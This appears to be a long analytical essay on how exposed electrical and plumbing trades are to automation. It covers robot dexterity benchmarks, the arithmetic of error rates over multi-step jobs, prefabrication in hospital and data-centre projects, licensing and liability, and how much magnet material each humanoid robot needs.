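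Repairs in older homes are the best protected, because they combine most of the difficulties Binder concedes. Reality Is Malleable's anonymous essay *Why Trades are Not Safe from AI and Robotics* also calls residential repair and renovation one of the last strongholds, but warns that workers displaced from new construction would crowd into it. Plumbers may be slightly less protected here than electricians, because rigid pipe is easier for a machine to handle than cable, but much of a plumber's work is in spaces where a robot would struggle to fit.

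Protection for repair work may still end within a working life. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 18 in 2026 would have 23 years of work left in 2050. That apprentice would be safe until retirement only if AGI came very late, or if repairs in old houses stayed too difficult for robots for decades after it came.

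## How well robots handle objects today

Robots' manual dexterity will largely determine whether repairs in old houses stay too difficult for them. In early 2026 robots were picking goods in warehouses with very few mistakes, but none had connected all the cables inside a desktop computer. Robots have improved quickly since then, especially since September.

### Grades for the tasks nearest to trade work

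Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They counted only robots that work without human control, and for each task they judged whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape. Each task received one of five grades:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
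3. Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled place.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do real work, but only in a few places or under restrictions.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, and it pays.

| Task | Grade, February 2026 | What robots had done | Nearest trade work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | Held planks in position while a person drove the screws | Mounting a consumer unit or a basin |
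| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Plugged connectors into ports that were easy to reach | Wiring a consumer unit |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Turned a key, laced a shoe, put earphones in their case | Seating a wire, starting a thread |
| Pick varied goods in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability, at close to human speed | Fetching parts |

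The two best results with connectors came from easier settings than a PC case. In one study, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector (USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C) with 100% success, but took 27 seconds each time. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Neither result shows that a robot could wire a consumer unit, because an electrician's cables end in bare copper and have to go into a crowded box.

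Warehouse picking is simpler than electrical or plumbing work, and the warehouse owner controls the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm fixed in one place, handles goods as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls for a person when it gets stuck.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be generalisation, a robot's ability to cope with objects and places it was not trained on. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in the setting where it was trained. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument is good for warehouse work but weaker for urgent repairs, such as fixing a burst pipe.

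### How robots learn from demonstrations

Most of these robots learned by imitation. Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person controls the robot remotely, often by moving an identical robot whose movements it copies, or by using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The person repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to reproduce the person's movements from what the robot's cameras recorded.

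Engineers first train a robot foundation model on a wide range of tasks, then fine-tune it (train it further) on one. Many of these models are vision-language-action models, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. Developers usually build them on networks that have already learned from text and pictures, so the robot training doesn't have to teach them what everyday objects such as teapots are.

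Training a robot model on many other tasks first mainly reduces the data it needs to learn a new one. The startup Physical Intelligence used the same household tasks to fine-tune its own foundation model and an ordinary vision-language model that had no robot training. According to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), its own model got 72% of the way through the tasks on average, while the other got 9% of the way and finished none. But Skild AI's *Introducing S1* cites research in which robots with enough recordings of one task did just as well without the earlier training. Collecting that many recordings is practical for a factory task that will be repeated a million times, but a plumber does too many different things, so robots in the trades would depend heavily on skills that carry over from other tasks.

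Teleoperation also limits what a robot can learn. Holson points out that the robot can't do better than the person it imitates, and that this person usually can't feel how hard the robot is pushing and has trouble controlling its fingers separately. In September 2025 he guessed from videos that most such robots were precise to within one to three centimetres, though he knew of one company that did better. That is precise enough to fold a towel, but not to put a wire into an electrical terminal, where the hole is only a few millimetres wide.

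### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who formerly worked at Google X and is now at OpenAI, published 15 tasks to find out when robots would be able to do more than fold towels. He divided the tasks into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal, and filmed himself doing them. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task without human control, within ten times Holson's own time, in an uncut video at normal speed.

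Less than four months later, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of them. In the table below, these are the tasks without a note.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door with a lever (unclaimed in January 2026) | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed in January 2026) |
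| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool (Xingdong Era, April 2026) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Wash peanut butter off the gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Some accounts credit Physical Intelligence with eleven tasks because they include peeling an orange. The company did not count that task because its robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbid. A robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era later peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Physical Intelligence's robot failed the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which is a hardware problem rather than an AI one.

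In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson calls the speed of progress "wild". He had expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest tasks. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

But a medal requires only one success on video, and Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on average in 52% of attempts. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). They also needed a lot of practice for each task. The sock took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of recordings, and Holson told Scientific American that a different sock, table or lighting might make the robot fail. In the key task, the robot picked up the key from a table, which is easier than sorting through a keyring in the hand,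 as Holson had originally proposed.

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks, including hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet, separating an egg, turning to page 67 of a paperback and carrying a coffee table through a door with a person (Holson, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*). By early September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Hammering the nail is the closest to trade work, and Holson chose it because it needs speed and a very firm grip. Even the two tasks meant to test long jobs take a person under five minutes.

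### Learning a task from one demonstration

If a robot needed eight hours of recordings for each fitting in an old house, as it did for a sock, training it would be impractical. Two companies announced a possible solution in August 2026, within about a week of each other.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model with a memory of 30 seconds. Someone performs a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of handheld grippers that record the motion. The recording goes into the model's memory and the robot tries the task at once, without further training. Across ten tasks, such as opening zips and jars, it succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of recordings per task and very little training, success rose to 83%. Generalist calls the tasks simple and short.

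The robots sometimes also handled situations that the demonstrations had not covered. One that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush used a banana when it had no brush. Another moved a sheet of paper that was covering the bowl. Renovation work is full of such obstacles, so this ability matters more for the trades than a slightly higher success rate with jars.

Skild AI's model, S1, works from one video of a person and handles tasks of up to ten minutes, including potting a plant, making pancakes and assembling a kit of parts. The robot first tried to pot the plant 11 minutes after recording of the video began. Skild AI reports 66% success on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for a similar model given written instructions instead of a video.

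The 66% is the success rate for each step, not for the whole task. When the robot failed at a step, a person fixed the problem so that the robot could try the next one. If each of 20 steps had a 66% chance of success and nobody helped, the robot would finish about one job in 4,000. Skild AI also found that ordinary training still works better if there is enough data. One video was as effective as about 380 demonstrations, but 2,000 demonstrations raised success to 86%.

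An electrician could perhaps show such a robot how to fit a new model of circuit-breaker and leave it to fit the rest. The method would be less useful for an unexpected fault. S1 coped well when objects had moved or someone had swapped them for similar ones, but did much worse when the scene required a substantially different plan from the one in the video, as repair work constantly does.

Skild AI's work with the manufacturer Foxconn is closer to an electrician's job. According to Nvidia, a two-armed robot assembling computer servers installs a busbar, a metal bar that carries a large current, and fastens 16 screws. Nvidia designs the servers and supplies Skild AI's computers, so it has an interest in the project's success. The robot also works in a factory, where the busbar goes in the same place each time.

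### Results since September 2026

Since September, general-purpose language models have overtaken models built specially for robots. They control a robot by writing code, so they were not expected to be very dexterous, and the first demonstrations were playful. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was very good.

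In later controlled tests, the robotics company XDOF had a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Robot models in general still do well at simple grasping and placing, but much worse at tasks that involve complicated contact, tools or flexible objects, and most of an electrician's work with cable involves all three.

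Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many tests into one index. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) calculates that the best model's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On tasks that need precision, the best model's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months.

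These figures are the odds of beating an old model, which may itself have been bad at the task. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, so a single attempt must take about three minutes and cost about $12. Playground therefore expects the time and cost per completed task to fall tenfold from fewer failures alone. If progress continues for a year at the pace since September, the model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks. At the pace of the last two years, it would finish about a quarter.

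Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the recent rise. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their language models specifically to control robots, because the best two models are much better at it than their coding ability would predict. If so, the improvement might be a one-off gain from a first effort, or the start of serious work on the problem by the largest AI companies.

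Companies that build robots also report progress, though their figures are harder to interpret. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, is spending a billion dollars to pay people to film themselves doing chores. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that its robots' success rate at chores had risen sixfold after one month. The earlier rate can't have been above 17%, or the new one would exceed 100%. Another company reached a 75% success rate on tasks such as screwing in a light bulb by adding a world model, which predicts how the scene will change when the robot acts (DeepTech深科技, *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？*, 2026). A bulb can be cross-threaded, as a pipe can, but its thread is much coarser and it takes much less force to turn.

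More developers now address generalisation. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says its model can control two-armed robots that are new to it, on tasks it has not been shown. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests generalisation by giving language models a simulated humanoid and five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then scoring them in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

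The grades from February are therefore probably too low for flexible objects on a table. They may still be about right for cables in a cramped box, since tying a rope in the open is much easier. The grades were out of date within the year, which matters to anyone using them to choose a career.

### Why small error rates ruin long jobs

If a job has 20 steps and each has to succeed, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps has a 36% chance of finishing the job (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

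Replacing a consumer unit has more steps than that. A unit with twelve circuits has at least 36 wires to connect, because each circuit needs a line, a neutral and an earth. A robot that connected each wire correctly 99% of the time would get all 36 right in 70% of homes, and one that did so 99.9% of the time would get them all right in 96%. Speed would matter much less. At 27 seconds per connection, the time for the rigid connectors, all 36 would take 16 minutes.

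The sum assumes that any mistake ends the job, which is not how people work. An electrician who misses the terminal pulls the wire back and tries again. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and that after a failure there is a probability *r* that it notices and has done no lasting damage. If it may then try once more, its chance of getting through the step is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*.

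If *p* is 95% and the robot can recover from every failure, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 36% without recovery. If it can recover from only half its failures, it finishes 59% of jobs. Teaching a robot to detect its mistakes can help as much as making it more precise. S1 often retried after failing, even on unfamiliar tasks, and Generalist reports that its model corrects some errors before they happen.

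A robot could detect many of its errors with the tests that electricians and plumbers already do at the end of a job, though a slightly loose wire may pass every test and overheat a year later. Recovering from an error is harder. A second attempt doesn't help if the fitting has seized, and some mistakes, such as drilling into a pipe, can't be undone.

A company could also have a person take over when the robot fails, as Amazon does with Vulcan. If the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, a 20-step job needs help once on average. At 99%, it needs help about once in five jobs, and one person could look after several robots if the failures could be fixed remotely.

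Robots can succeed 99% of the time on some tasks. Rivière and Denain report that a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. But the napkins were all alike, and the robot had been trained on napkins. No robot has shown anything close to that reliability on a long sequence of different, unfamiliar steps.

### The argument from touch

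Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most developers of humanoids don't try to reproduce them. They train robots mainly on video, and he thinks robots can't learn real dexterity that way, however much video they receive. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, he also warned in Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well mistakenly assume it has a person's general competence.

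People with little or no feeling in their hands can handle objects. Binder cites amputees who weld with a split hook. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to handle objects well by watching their hands.

The Olympics provided similar evidence from robots. Holson had expected the key and the peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both tasks without one. Cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, show the bread sinking and the rubber fingertips bending when the knife presses down, and the network learns to use this as a measure of force. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do.

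Brooks is therefore probably wrong if he means that robots need a humanlike sense of touch for most manual tasks. His case is stronger for the trades. A camera can only replace touch where it has a view, and a plumber tightening a nut behind a basin often can't see the nut. Metal doesn't sink visibly under pressure as bread does, so a camera would show little sign that a brass thread was about to strip. The amputee with a hook also has a human brain, years of practice and some sense, through the harness, of how hard the cable is pulling.

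A torque sensor in a robot's wrist can detect a crossed thread without any skin, as automatic screwdriving stations already do. Touch sensors for fingers exist too, but Holson describes them as worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. Binder may therefore be right that people will keep their advantage longest in work done by feel, but such work doesn't seem impossible for robots in principle.

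### Does a robot hand need billions of hours of practice?

*On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, a Steel For Fuel essay that recommends the trades, estimates that a person has had 184,000 hours of practice with their hands by age 21. A child hears about 150 million words while growing up, but a leading language model trains on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. If a robot hand learns as inefficiently as a language model, it needs billions of hours of training.

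The 184,000 hours are all the hours in 21 years, including sleep. If a young person sleeps nine or ten hours a day on average, about 110,000 waking hours remain, and the hands are idle for many of those. This correction alone doesn't change the unfavourable conclusion about robots, because ten thousand times 110,000 is still over a billion.

The comparison with language is the weaker part of the essay's argument. A language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, far more than any child learns from conversation. A robot electrician would need a much narrower range of skills, so it may need less data. Most of the 10²⁷ hand positions the essay calculates, from 27 joints with ten positions each, are also irrelevant to any given task, and a two-fingered gripper managed ten of Holson's tasks.

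Actual training runs have used far less data. Generalist's earlier model, GEN-1, was trained on over 500,000 hours of recorded human movement and reached 99% success on several tasks, according to Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning*. S1 reached its 66% with 100,000 hours, a ten-thousandth of a billion. These results show that robots can learn useful skills from far less than a billion hours of data. They don't refute the estimate for complete human dexterity, because these robots can do much less than a person's hands can. GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that some of what a robot needs can come from text, images and code.

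Collecting a billion hours is also now conceivable. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trains its base models without any robot data, using cheap devices that people wear at work. At an assumed $10 an hour, Figure's billion dollars would buy 100 million hours of video. If 500,000 tradespeople wore cameras and sensor gloves for a working year of 2,000 hours, they would record a billion hours of the work that robots would need to learn, though they might reasonably refuse to take part.

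### Heat and falls

A robot with good hands would still have to stay upright and keep working all day, and plumbing involves a lot of crouching. Leg motors are a weak point because they heat up even when the robot is only holding a crouch. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy a person's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched.

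The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, also overheats. A year or two ago it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most and then had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes, according to Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before resting for 10, so it spends between a third and 60% of its time working. Unitree builds its robots cheaply, and those with better motors may overheat less. Overheating is an ordinary engineering problem that larger motors, cooling or a lighter arm can reduce, though these fixes may add weight or expense.

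Falls are more dangerous to other people. Most legged humanoids have to keep moving their joints to stay balanced, so they collapse if the power fails. At the Beijing robot games in August 2026, most of the robots in the 100 metres crashed into the padded wall at the end and one caught fire, Scientific American reports. Small faults can also make robots fall. Agility Robotics found that some of its robots, after thousands of steps without trouble, fell over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and crouching had begun to pull a cable loose. When the robot stood up again, the cable reconnected and the fault disappeared.

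A robot that stops itself from falling can still hurt someone, because it has to throw a leg forward very fast. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, but plans to let them out with software that slows or stops them when someone comes close. 1X, which wants to put humanoids into homes, has made its robot light and soft, but still excludes families with young children from its first trials. A light robot does less harm if it falls, but has more difficulty lifting heavy objects such as boilers.

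A wheeled robot doesn't fall over when the power goes off, costs less than a legged one and can carry a bigger battery. Holson prefers wheels for safety. A wheeled robot would suit work that involves moving between the flats on one floor of a new building, but in an older house somebody would have to carry it up to the loft.

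## Robots and prefabrication on building sites

Most robots already working on building sites have neither fingers nor legs. Each does a single step, such as drilling or marking out, and people do the rest. Rivière and Denain point out that contractors can't arrange a changing site around a robot. But contractors can reduce the dexterity the work needs by assembling pipes and cables in a workshop or by choosing parts that push together.

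### Drilling, marking out and digging

Before electricians and plumbers can hang cable trays and pipes in a large building, somebody has to drill thousands of holes in the ceilings. Jaibot, a mobile machine with a drill on an arm, drills them using the building's digital model. According to its maker, Hilti, a worker loads the drilling plan onto a tablet and positions the robot with a surveying instrument. The robot then drills the holes on its own, and can scan its path for pipes and beams beforehand.

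*Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025) describes a contractor's trial of a drilling robot on a headquarters building in Austin, Texas. One operator used the robot to drill 355 of the 378 holes on the lower level in 12 working hours, or about one every two minutes, and nobody needed a ladder. The robot doesn't rely on floor markings, so drilling began before the crew had poured the ground floor, which saved about two weeks. But the robot can't reach above 16.5 feet (5 metres), and the trades had to settle the position of every anchor earlier than usual.

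Dewalt, another toolmaker, has a robot that drills holes in data-centre floors for the legs that support overhead pipes and cables and the stops that hold server racks in place. According to Dewalt, it drilled over 90,000 holes with 99.97% accuracy, and on one project it cut the cost per hole from $65 to $20 (Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction* (2026)). If accuracy means the share of holes in the right place, about 27 were misplaced. Few robots are nearly that reliable at any task, but this one drills very similar holes in flat, empty floors.

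Layout means marking on the floor where walls, pipes and outlets will go. Each trade traditionally sends two people to measure from the drawings and snap chalk lines. The FieldPrinter, a small wheeled robot from Dusty Robotics, prints all the trades' marks at once. In 2025 researchers studied its use on an eight-storey medical office building in Los Angeles. Dusty Robotics' *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026) reports that the work took 824 hours of labour, compared with an estimated 2,500 by hand. The 824 hours include 204 extra hours engineers spent combining the trades' drawings into one file without conflicts. Dusty and the building's main contractor both supplied data, and the 2,500 figure comes from a model built from contractors' estimates.

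Weather and other crews also delayed the robot, which worked six or more hours on only 48% of its days. People had to mark about 1% of each floor by hand where something was in the way. Contractors who pay for the labour still seem to find layout robots worthwhile. Robins & Morton's *Five Ways Dusty Robotics Transforms Layout Processes* describes a job on which the trade contractors helped to pay the rental because the robot had saved them so much time.

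The two-thirds saving in Los Angeles amounted to about 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year, shared among four trades on a building of 350,000 square feet. A robot that does only one step can save no more than the hours that step takes. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* (2025) summarises a study of ten construction robots on real projects, which worked up to 2.3 times as fast as traditional methods. If drilling took a tenth of an electrician's hours on a project, a robot that drilled 2.3 times as fast would cut the total by less than 6%, and one that needed no attention at all would cut it by 10%.

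Larger machines are now starting to work alone too. For years, small machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success, but that is beginning to change (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*). Bedrock Robotics fits existing excavators with equipment that lets them dig without an operator, and contractors already use them on American infrastructure projects (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). In November the contractor MasTec arranged to use robots from the startup Gritt across its solar sites (Thibault, 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*). Solar farms suit robots unusually well because they consist of thousands of identical panels on open ground.

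Drain crews have used inspection robots for decades, driving wheeled cameras through sewers. Many plumbers push a simpler camera down household drains on a cable. The camera finds the blockage or crack, which can save a lot of digging, but people still have to steer it and make the repair.

None of these machines connects a wire or joins a pipe. Even ceiling-drilling robots are not yet used on a large scale, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*. McKinsey thinks large-scale use of humanoids on sites may be a decade away, and it lists pulling wires and installing pipes in tight spaces among the tasks they might do in ten years or more. It also says recent advances could shorten that time, and robots' progress with flexible objects since September makes this more likely.

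### Moving the work into a factory

McKinsey notes that most automation in construction happens off site, in factories that make parts of buildings. Factory workers have a bench, good light and parts that are always in the same place, and these conditions help a robot even more than a person. Prefabrication therefore makes some electrical and plumbing work easier to automate, even if robot hands don't improve.

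Electricians and plumbers already work with prefabricated parts on large projects. Bathroom pods arrive by lorry as complete bathrooms, and multi-trade racks are steel frames that hold the pipes, ducts and cable trays for a length of corridor. Manufacturers also build whole power rooms, with the switchgear wired and tested before delivery, so the site crew mainly connects the incoming and outgoing cables. Over 250 contractors surveyed by the consultancy FMI said that prefabrication took 18% of their craft workers' hours on average, and they expected this to reach 34% within five years, Building Design+Construction reports. The 34% may be too high, because contractors have an incentive to be optimistic about prefabrication.

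### Counting the hours at a Denver hospital

*Prefabrication Benefits & Drivers for Successful Implementation* (2014), by the construction company Mortenson, describes in unusual detail how prefabrication affects labour. Mortenson had to build a 360-bed hospital in Denver in 29.5 months, when traditional methods would have taken 36. It had 440 of the 562 bathrooms made as prefabricated pods.

In traditional construction, framers, plumbers, electricians and tilers take turns working in a bathroom where two people can barely work at once. A factory in Massachusetts did all of this work for the hospital's bathroom pods and also fitted the mirrors and toilet-paper holders. On site, a crew lifted each pod into the building, moved it across the floor and lowered it into a recess in the concrete. Plumbers and electricians then connected it to the building's pipes and cables.

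The bathroom pods moved 78,000 hours of labour off site, or about 177 per bathroom. They reduced total labour, on and off site, by 27,700 hours, or about 63 per bathroom. Not all of the other components saved labour.

| Component | Number | Hours moved off site | Change in total hours | Change in direct cost | Working days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom pods | 440 | 78,000 | −27,700 | +4.6% | 52 |
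| Multi-trade racks | 166 | 24,000 | +4,700 | +21.7% | 20 |
| Panels behind the beds, with power and gas outlets | 376 | 16,000 | −1,300 | +7.6% | 0 |
| Exterior wall panels | 346 | 33,000 | −5,000 | −3.7% | 41 |

The racks are the closest to ordinary electrical and plumbing work, and each took about 28 more hours of labour than building in place would have. Workers had to build the racks, carry them in, lift them to the ceiling and join the pipes and cables across the five-foot gaps between racks. Mortenson still considered them worthwhile because they kept workers out of crowded corridors and shortened the schedule.

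All these savings are estimates. In *A Value-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis of Prefabrication Processes in the Healthcare Sector*, Antillón, Morris and Gregor compared the real project with a hypothetical one built entirely on site, using figures from the companies involved. Gregor worked for Mortenson, but the company had little reason to invent the extra cost of the racks. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Benefits and Barriers of Off Site Construction in Hospital Projects* (2021) also said that building off site was no cheaper in itself, and that any savings came from finishing sooner. In Denver the pods added $416,000 to direct costs but avoided about $3.1 million in overheads by shortening the project.

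Mortenson does not report how many hours remained on site. For a more recent project, a federal laboratory with 66 racks, the contractor JE Dunn estimates that 70% of the racks' site hours moved to a workshop. At the laboratory, a Jaibot drilled the holes for the ceiling anchors. Small crews rolled the racks into place on castors, raised them with electric forklifts and fastened them to rods hanging from the anchors. The job did not require a robot with fingers, because most of the fiddly work had already been done in the workshop and people did the rest.

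### Who does the work in the factory

Electricians and plumbers may still do the work that moves off site. JE Dunn's mechanical contractor did the plumbing on the racks itself, in a workshop five miles from the site, and an electrical contractor installed the electrical parts. Contractors that employ electricians can also profit from the change. In October, Fisk Electric won a $24 million contract for modular work on a data centre in Houston (Bousquin, 2026, *Fisk Electric wins $24M modular contract for Houston data center*).

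Prefabricated work does require less skill, however. The trade magazine EC&M advises electrical contractors that a prefabrication shop lets them give standardised work to less skilled employees at a lower wage, and that fully qualified electricians shouldn't spend their time on it. Electricians could therefore lose work to lower-paid people long before they lose it to robots. Robots may later take over this work too. One maker of bathroom pods told Building Design+Construction that its digital models now translate directly into instructions for production robots, which make many of the parts. Ten years earlier, its workers built pods much as they would ordinary bathrooms, only indoors.

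Wages partly determine how quickly prefabrication spreads, which is consistent with the counterargument from high labour costs. *Modeling and Likelihood Prediction of Prefabrication Feasibility for Electrical Construction Firms* finds that four industry conditions significantly affect whether prefabrication is feasible for an electrical firm: labour costs, regional growth, competition and union resistance.

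### Easier fittings and replaceable modules

A push-fit pipe fitting contains a rubber seal and a ring of small teeth. The plumber cuts the pipe square, smooths the end and pushes it in until it stops, with no flame, solder or thread. Plug-in wiring similarly simplifies electricians' work, because a factory cuts the cables to length and puts a connector on each end. USESI, an electrical distributor, says this saves 40 to 75% of direct labour. It sells the product, so the upper figure is somewhat doubtful, but plugging in a cable is quicker than stripping and fastening three wires.

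Plug-in connectors and push-fit joints help a robot more than they help a skilled person, because a robot can insert a plug much more easily than bare copper. Push-fit joints also remove the danger of crossing a thread. But the robot would still have to reach the old pipe and cut it cleanly, in a space that may be barely wider than the cutter.

Repair can change in a similar way. Technicians in data centres and aircraft hangars often replace a whole faulty unit, then mend it later on a bench or throw it away. Household plumbers do the same when they change the cartridge in a tap instead of working on its washers. Robots could do many more repairs if faulty parts always slid out and new ones slid in. Replacing modules works well when the fault is inside one, but a corroded pipe in a wall or a damaged cable under the floor is not part of any module.

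### New buildings and old houses

The owner of a data centre can choose all of these methods before construction begins. The rooms repeat, the cable routes can stay open, and the designer can leave enough space for a machine to reach every connection. Hospital layouts repeat less, and even in Denver, where the contractor was determined to prefabricate as much as possible, 122 bathrooms were too large to ship or too unlike the others, and the outside walls of the lower three floors varied too much for panels.

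Old commercial buildings fall somewhere in between. Dusty Robotics' *How Deacon Flipped the Script on Construction Sequencing* describes a layout robot on a project to turn part of an existing building into a clinic with 75 exam rooms while other tenants stayed. A contractor that clears a floor and draws up a new digital model recreates many of the conditions of new construction, so the building's age matters less than whether the space has been cleared.

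Families rarely empty their houses for building work. A finished bathroom pod won't fit through the front door or up the stairs, and few homes have a digital model that shows where the cables run. The United States has nearly 150 million homes, about half of them built before the early 1980s, and completes about 1.5 million more a year. At that rate, if nobody demolished any, about four fifths of the homes standing in 2050 would be ones that exist today.

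Renovating old homes to suit robots could be faster than replacing them with new ones. If owners rewired their homes every 40 years on average and always chose plug-in cables in accessible channels, more than half of old homes would have them by 2050. But an electrician would first have to open the walls and remove the old wiring, which is the hardest work for robots. Plug-in wiring also costs more upfront and might not benefit the owner for decades, so an owner who expects to move in seven years has little reason to pay for it.

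### Licences, codes and liability

A licence belongs to a person or a business, so a robot can't hold one. American states that license electricians generally let apprentices do electrical work only under a licensed electrician's supervision. A contractor could treat a robot as a tool, as it already treats a Jaibot, and keep a licensed electrician in charge. Many states limit the number of apprentices each electrician may supervise, but they wrote those limits for people. It's mostly an open question how many robots one electrician could supervise, and whether the electrician could do so from another city.

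Electrical and plumbing codes are less of an obstacle, because they mainly specify the finished installation, such as the size of a cable or the slope of a drain, and contain few rules about who or what does the work. An inspector must still see the work, which is awkward if a pod arrives with its walls closed. JE Dunn's team agreed the inspections with the local authority before making the racks, pressure-tested the pipes in the workshop and kept full records. This took extra planning, but the code did not prevent the team from moving the work off site.

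Signing off the work is harder to automate. The British certificate for a new electrical installation has to name whoever is responsible for design, construction, and inspection and testing, and in a house one electrician often signs for all three. A robot could take every reading, but the electrician would have to vouch for connections nobody saw it make. If one later started a fire, the customer would probably claim against the contractor, who might blame the robot's maker. Until insurers have seen enough such cases to price the risk, many contractors will want a person on site to check.

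Insurers can also encourage contractors to use robots. Dusty Robotics reports that one contractor using the FieldPrinter got a discount on its workers' compensation premium because its employees spent less time kneeling and bending. Contractors that send robots up ladders or into crawl spaces instead of people could get similar discounts, as long as the robots didn't cause more expensive accidents.

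A rule that requires a licensed electrician on every job would protect experienced electricians much better than beginners. A contractor could meet it with one licence holder and several robots, and hire fewer apprentices. Young people who choose the trade for its job security would have to get through an apprenticeship before the rule protected them.

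## How much magnet material robots need

Licensing rules could delay even the first robot electrician, but a shortage of magnets would matter only once companies build robots in bulk. How soon a shortage would matter depends on how much magnet material each robot contains and how much of the world's supply other buyers already take. Alden has worked this out step by step, starting from a single humanoid.

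### The magnets in one robot

Robot makers don't publish the weight of the magnets in their robots, so the available figures are estimates. Alden found that published estimates converge on 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnet per humanoid. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kilograms for a robot with more than 40 motors. Nandi (2026), in *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, reports up to 3.5 kilograms in Tesla's Optimus.

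Other analysts count only the rare earths, which make up about 30% of a magnet. In *Humanoids’ Insatiable Hunger for Minerals*, Morgan Stanley's Rahul Anand estimates that each robot needs about 1 kilogram of rare earths, which implies a little over 3 kilograms of magnets. In *The next commodity battleground*, written for the consultancy CRU, Nikolic estimates 1 to 2 kilograms, and the upper figure implies nearly 7 kilograms of magnets. These estimates may not be independent, since several seem to describe the same robot, Optimus.

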